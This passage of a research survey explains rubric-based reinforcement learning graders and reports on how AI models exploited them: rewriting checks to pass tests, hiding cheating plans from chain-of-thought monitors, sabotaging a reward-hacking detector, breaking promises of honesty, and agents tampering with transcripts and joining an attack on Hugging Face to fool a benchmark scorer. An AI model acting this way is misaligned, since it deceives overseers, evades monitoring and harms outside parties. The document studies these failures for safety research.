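0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0
```

Of the 28 pairs of responses, 15 are tied. GRPO gives the six top-scoring responses the same advantage, about +0.47, even if one is clearer or more accurate than the others. The other two get −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but doesn't learn which of the top six to prefer.

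Ties are common because each verdict is only true or false. A response that mentions a stroke in passing and one that explains it carefully both meet the criterion in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. They trained two policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the policies' answers to four sets of medical and scientific test questions.

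Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, which is little better than chance, but they scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons where GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Training on this judge's ratings raised one policy's score on scholarly questions from 0.557 to 0.589, although most of the differences were smaller.

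Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's ratings and its true-or-false verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, and found the ratings less accurate. Policies trained on the ratings still did better, so some extra errors may be worth accepting if the scores distinguish between more responses. This probably depends on the errors being hard to exploit.

### The order of the verdict and the explanation

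Zhang and colleagues also varied what the judge writes. HealthBench-style judging usually puts an explanation before the verdict, but policies did best or tied for best in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict first. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, perhaps because a mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. The order mattered less with GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that can think before writing either part.

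In the last comparison, the judge marked either one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. For 16 responses and an average rubric of 7.5 criteria, marking criteria separately takes 120 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 16. But marking the whole rubric at once produced more groups with all scores equal, and it gave better policies in only six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the start of the list.

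Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges mark all of a rubric's criteria in a single request, which may have made GPT-4o-mini more lenient. But when they marked a medical sample one criterion at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Testing with a different judge or rubric

Zhang and colleagues used a separate judge for testing so that a policy couldn't raise its test score by exploiting the judge it was trained with. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to monitor for this exploitation during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade responses to prompts unlike those in training. The share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met shows how much it overrates the policy.

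A stronger judge can make the same mistakes. For example, policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled a more trusted judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested another form of monitoring in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases in a judge and had an AI agent search the training logs for signs of exploitation. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. The agent identified all six of these runs without being told about the judge.

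A new judge that uses the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric omits. Some researchers try to keep the policy from exploiting such gaps. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the rubric varies, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training starts. Policies trained with either method still need to be tested on different criteria.

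HealthBench partly served as such a test for Mahmoud and colleagues, because physicians had written its rubrics independently of the training rubrics. Its scores showed the late decline under the weak judge. But with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose by about ten points, while the panel's overall rating of responses to HealthBench prompts, made without a rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Both sets of rubrics reward completeness, so the physicians' criteria may have missed some of the same faults as the training criteria. The panel could also have undervalued the extra detail. Physicians could settle this by comparing responses from before and after training, but in this study they only helped check how the judges graded older models' answers.

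## Grader exploitation in frontier training

Most policies in the experiments described so far were small, and the researchers had often planted the grader's fault themselves. Developers of much larger models have reported similar behaviour in their own training runs, where the faults were accidental. These reports are harder for outsiders to check because the developer usually controls the environments, graders and transcripts.

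### OpenAI's monitor for coding tasks

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described one such case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks. The model could edit files and run commands, and unit tests determined its reward. It found two ways to pass without the tests properly checking its code. Both exploited the environment rather than the tests for a single problem, so each could earn rewards on many tasks.

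The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, often contained an explicit plan to get around the tests. Baker and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read each transcript and flag cheating. It caught 95% of the cases when the transcript included the reasoning, but only 60% when it included just the model's actions.

The researchers then made the monitor part of the reward, so that the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. An invented example shows the risk. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and a flag from the monitor costs 1 point:

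| Attempt | Tests | Monitor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheating, with no plan written out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Real solution | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At first nearly all cheating falls in the second row, so the penalty removes the reason to cheat. But if a group contains one response from the third row and no real solution, training reinforces that response as strongly as it would a correct program.

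A small amount of training with a chain-of-thought monitor made the model more capable and reduced its cheating. With more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan and the monitor could not reliably detect the cheating. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking. They advise developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, even though this means giving up a way to reduce some bad behaviour.

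A monitor whose verdict affects the reward is itself a grader, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors, as small policies did with language-model judges. The study doesn't establish how much pressure is safe, since it covers one type of task and one family of models. The 95% figure also applies only to exploits the researchers already knew about. Developers can fix known loopholes, so a monitor is most useful for finding unknown ones, where its accuracy is harder to measure.

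### Graders that saw the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. OpenAI's past training may not all have followed these recommendations. Companies have also differed on whether to grade reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's safety reward model, for example, deliberately scored it along with the answer.

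OpenAI accidentally gave some of its graders access to the chain of thought. It discovered this when it built a system to scan its training runs for the problem. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's account of the error. It reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts, for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

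OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Giving the graders access to the models' reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the rewards, and a separate measure of how well monitors could read that reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on that measure.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, but says these tests could miss a small, specific effect. If the policy mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only for those, the policy could learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The pressure would fall on 0.1% of 1.5%, or 0.0015%, of all trajectories. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. Redwood argues that frontier training is so large that even a tiny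 share of trajectories could exceed the amount used in most published experiments. The correct figure weakens that argument, but outsiders can't check whether it still holds because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately rewarded certain kinds of reasoning. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than the accidental training had, and the reasoning didn't change substantially. However, those experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. A policy may learn to leave out rare remarks faster or slower than it learns to sound confident.

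Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes. These figures do not measure how often the exposed reasoning changed a score.

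Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may also not be enough to keep it informative. In its review of the OpenAI error, Redwood notes that rewarding only a model's outputs can change its reasoning too, and that a new model can pick up uninformative reasoning from an older model's outputs. Redwood considers both effects plausibly more important than the accidental grading.

### Anthropic's production environments

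In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat on coding tasks changes a model's behaviour elsewhere (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in a prompt or through further training on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments they had chosen because they knew them to be vulnerable, all of which Anthropic had used to train its own models.

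As expected, the model learned to exploit the graders. As it did, it also got worse on tests of behaviour that the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users in some tests, and in others it reasoned about harmful goals or pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

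Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training based on human feedback, using conversational prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved acceptably in similar conversations but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced its wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. The researchers' explanation is that cheating is associated with other bad conduct in human-written text, so rewarding a model for cheating can encourage that conduct too. Permitting the cheating seems to weaken that association.

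Inoculation prompts permit tampering, whereas the prompts in Countdown-Code forbade it, but they don't repair the grader. A developer who wants working programs still has to close the loophole or reject the false solutions, so inoculation is mainly useful for loopholes that a developer can't close or hasn't found. It may not always be enough even then. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways.

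Anthropic's study shows that exploiting real training graders can cause misbehaviour well beyond programming. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and selected vulnerable environments. Supplying the methods is somewhat realistic, since public text already describes many ways to cheat on tests. But a model that rarely discovers loopholes would get less practice at cheating than the one in the study, and might not change in the same way.

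### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model can exploit a grader without representing it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more specifically for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Belief here means information that the model has absorbed and acts on.

Asking the model directly would be unreliable, as it might recognise the question as a test. The researchers instead changed its beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos:

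1. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers option A and OpenAI's leadership prefers option B.
2. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each chose A.

```
gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A and the leadership prefers B
      − rate of A when the grader prefers B and the leadership prefers A
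```

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The documents have to describe two opposing preferences because a model told only that graders like A may infer that users like it too. Because of this inference, early experiments with a single preference couldn't show which party a model had learned to please. The test with opposing preferences correctly identified the party in three models trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, at least on short Python tasks.

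They then applied it to two checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. Neither had received safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
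|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest. The gap is large because documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty almost eliminated the behaviour. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

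The gap could have grown partly because a more capable checkpoint uses the documents better. To check the broader trend, the researchers also compared style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to follow the grader rose over training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. A general improvement in using documents should have affected both.

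These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to graders. They don't measure how often the released o3 deceives people, since that model had received safety training. The increase also varied between tasks. Still, the same method gave a mean gap of 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version of it trained to cheat on tests. This fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat has wider effects.

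Reading a model's chain of thought can miss the grader's influence. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic monitor that examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of attention to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned it. With Claude Fable 5, changing the model's internal representation of the grader altered its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence of influence than a remark in a transcript, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

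### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make an evaluation almost impossible to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

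METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the evaluation environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In some attempts, for example, the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
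| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, but this may underestimate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding these attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

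METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. It also warned that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the detected rate could differ under other wording.

This evaluation involved no training, and it can't show that earlier training on graders caused the cheating. But an automatic checker that missed these attempts would reward them with full marks, as in the last row.

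METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, and gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would want to know whether the model had improved or learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

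### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

A month later, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. In an attempt to pass the evaluation, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that developed Math-Verify. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and the messages they had exchanged.

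The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. An agent given one of these tasks could pass only by fooling the scorer, the program that grades the attempts. Within hours, the agents found a way to generate the secret strings without solving their tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a string obtained the wrong way.

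That expectation was mistaken, but it led agents to look for ways to make an illegitimate success appear legitimate. At least 20% of those in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Agents also searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. To Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers.

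This conclusion rests on the agents' written reasoning and messages, which were generally consistent with each other. The investigators read only a small part of the material and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the rest. They acknowledge that it made errors and may have presented the agents too favourably. OpenAI also controlled what non-public information they could publish. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report argues that a truly independent investigation would need much wider access and editorial freedom.

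The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so it can't establish whether training on graders had taught the models to value a high score above everything else. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI withheld some details of that model's training. The task instructions had also warned that agents would fail if they used any other weakness, which suggested that their methods would be checked.

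A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, investigator Ajeya Cotra's personal account on Planned Obsolescence, suggests a simpler explanation. An agent that tries very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator, without treating the score as a goal in itself. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers pursuing a grader's approval whether for its own sake or for another purpose. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to see what the agents did when passing the scorer no longer helped with anything else.

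The benchmark's design clearly contributed to the cheating. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to keep looking for a way around the scorer, and large budgets let some of them search for days. Developers can remove impossible tasks before an evaluation, and should probably do the same before training, because agents can only earn reward on such tasks by cheating. Removing them wouldn't stop agents from cheating on tasks that are difficult but possible.

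### Reports since October 2026

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September after an internal research model gained limited internet access. Singh reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Cutting off internet access limits the harm an agent can do while trying to pass a task, but it doesn't make the task's grader more accurate.

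OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) stated that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also tests during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. As an example, it says a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. This monitoring continues the approach of Baker and colleagues, and still depends on the intention appearing in the model's reasoning.

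Outside researchers may soon be able to examine the link between rewards and behaviour more directly. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. A team from Apollo will spend four months inside the company with access to selected checkpoints and training data. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.
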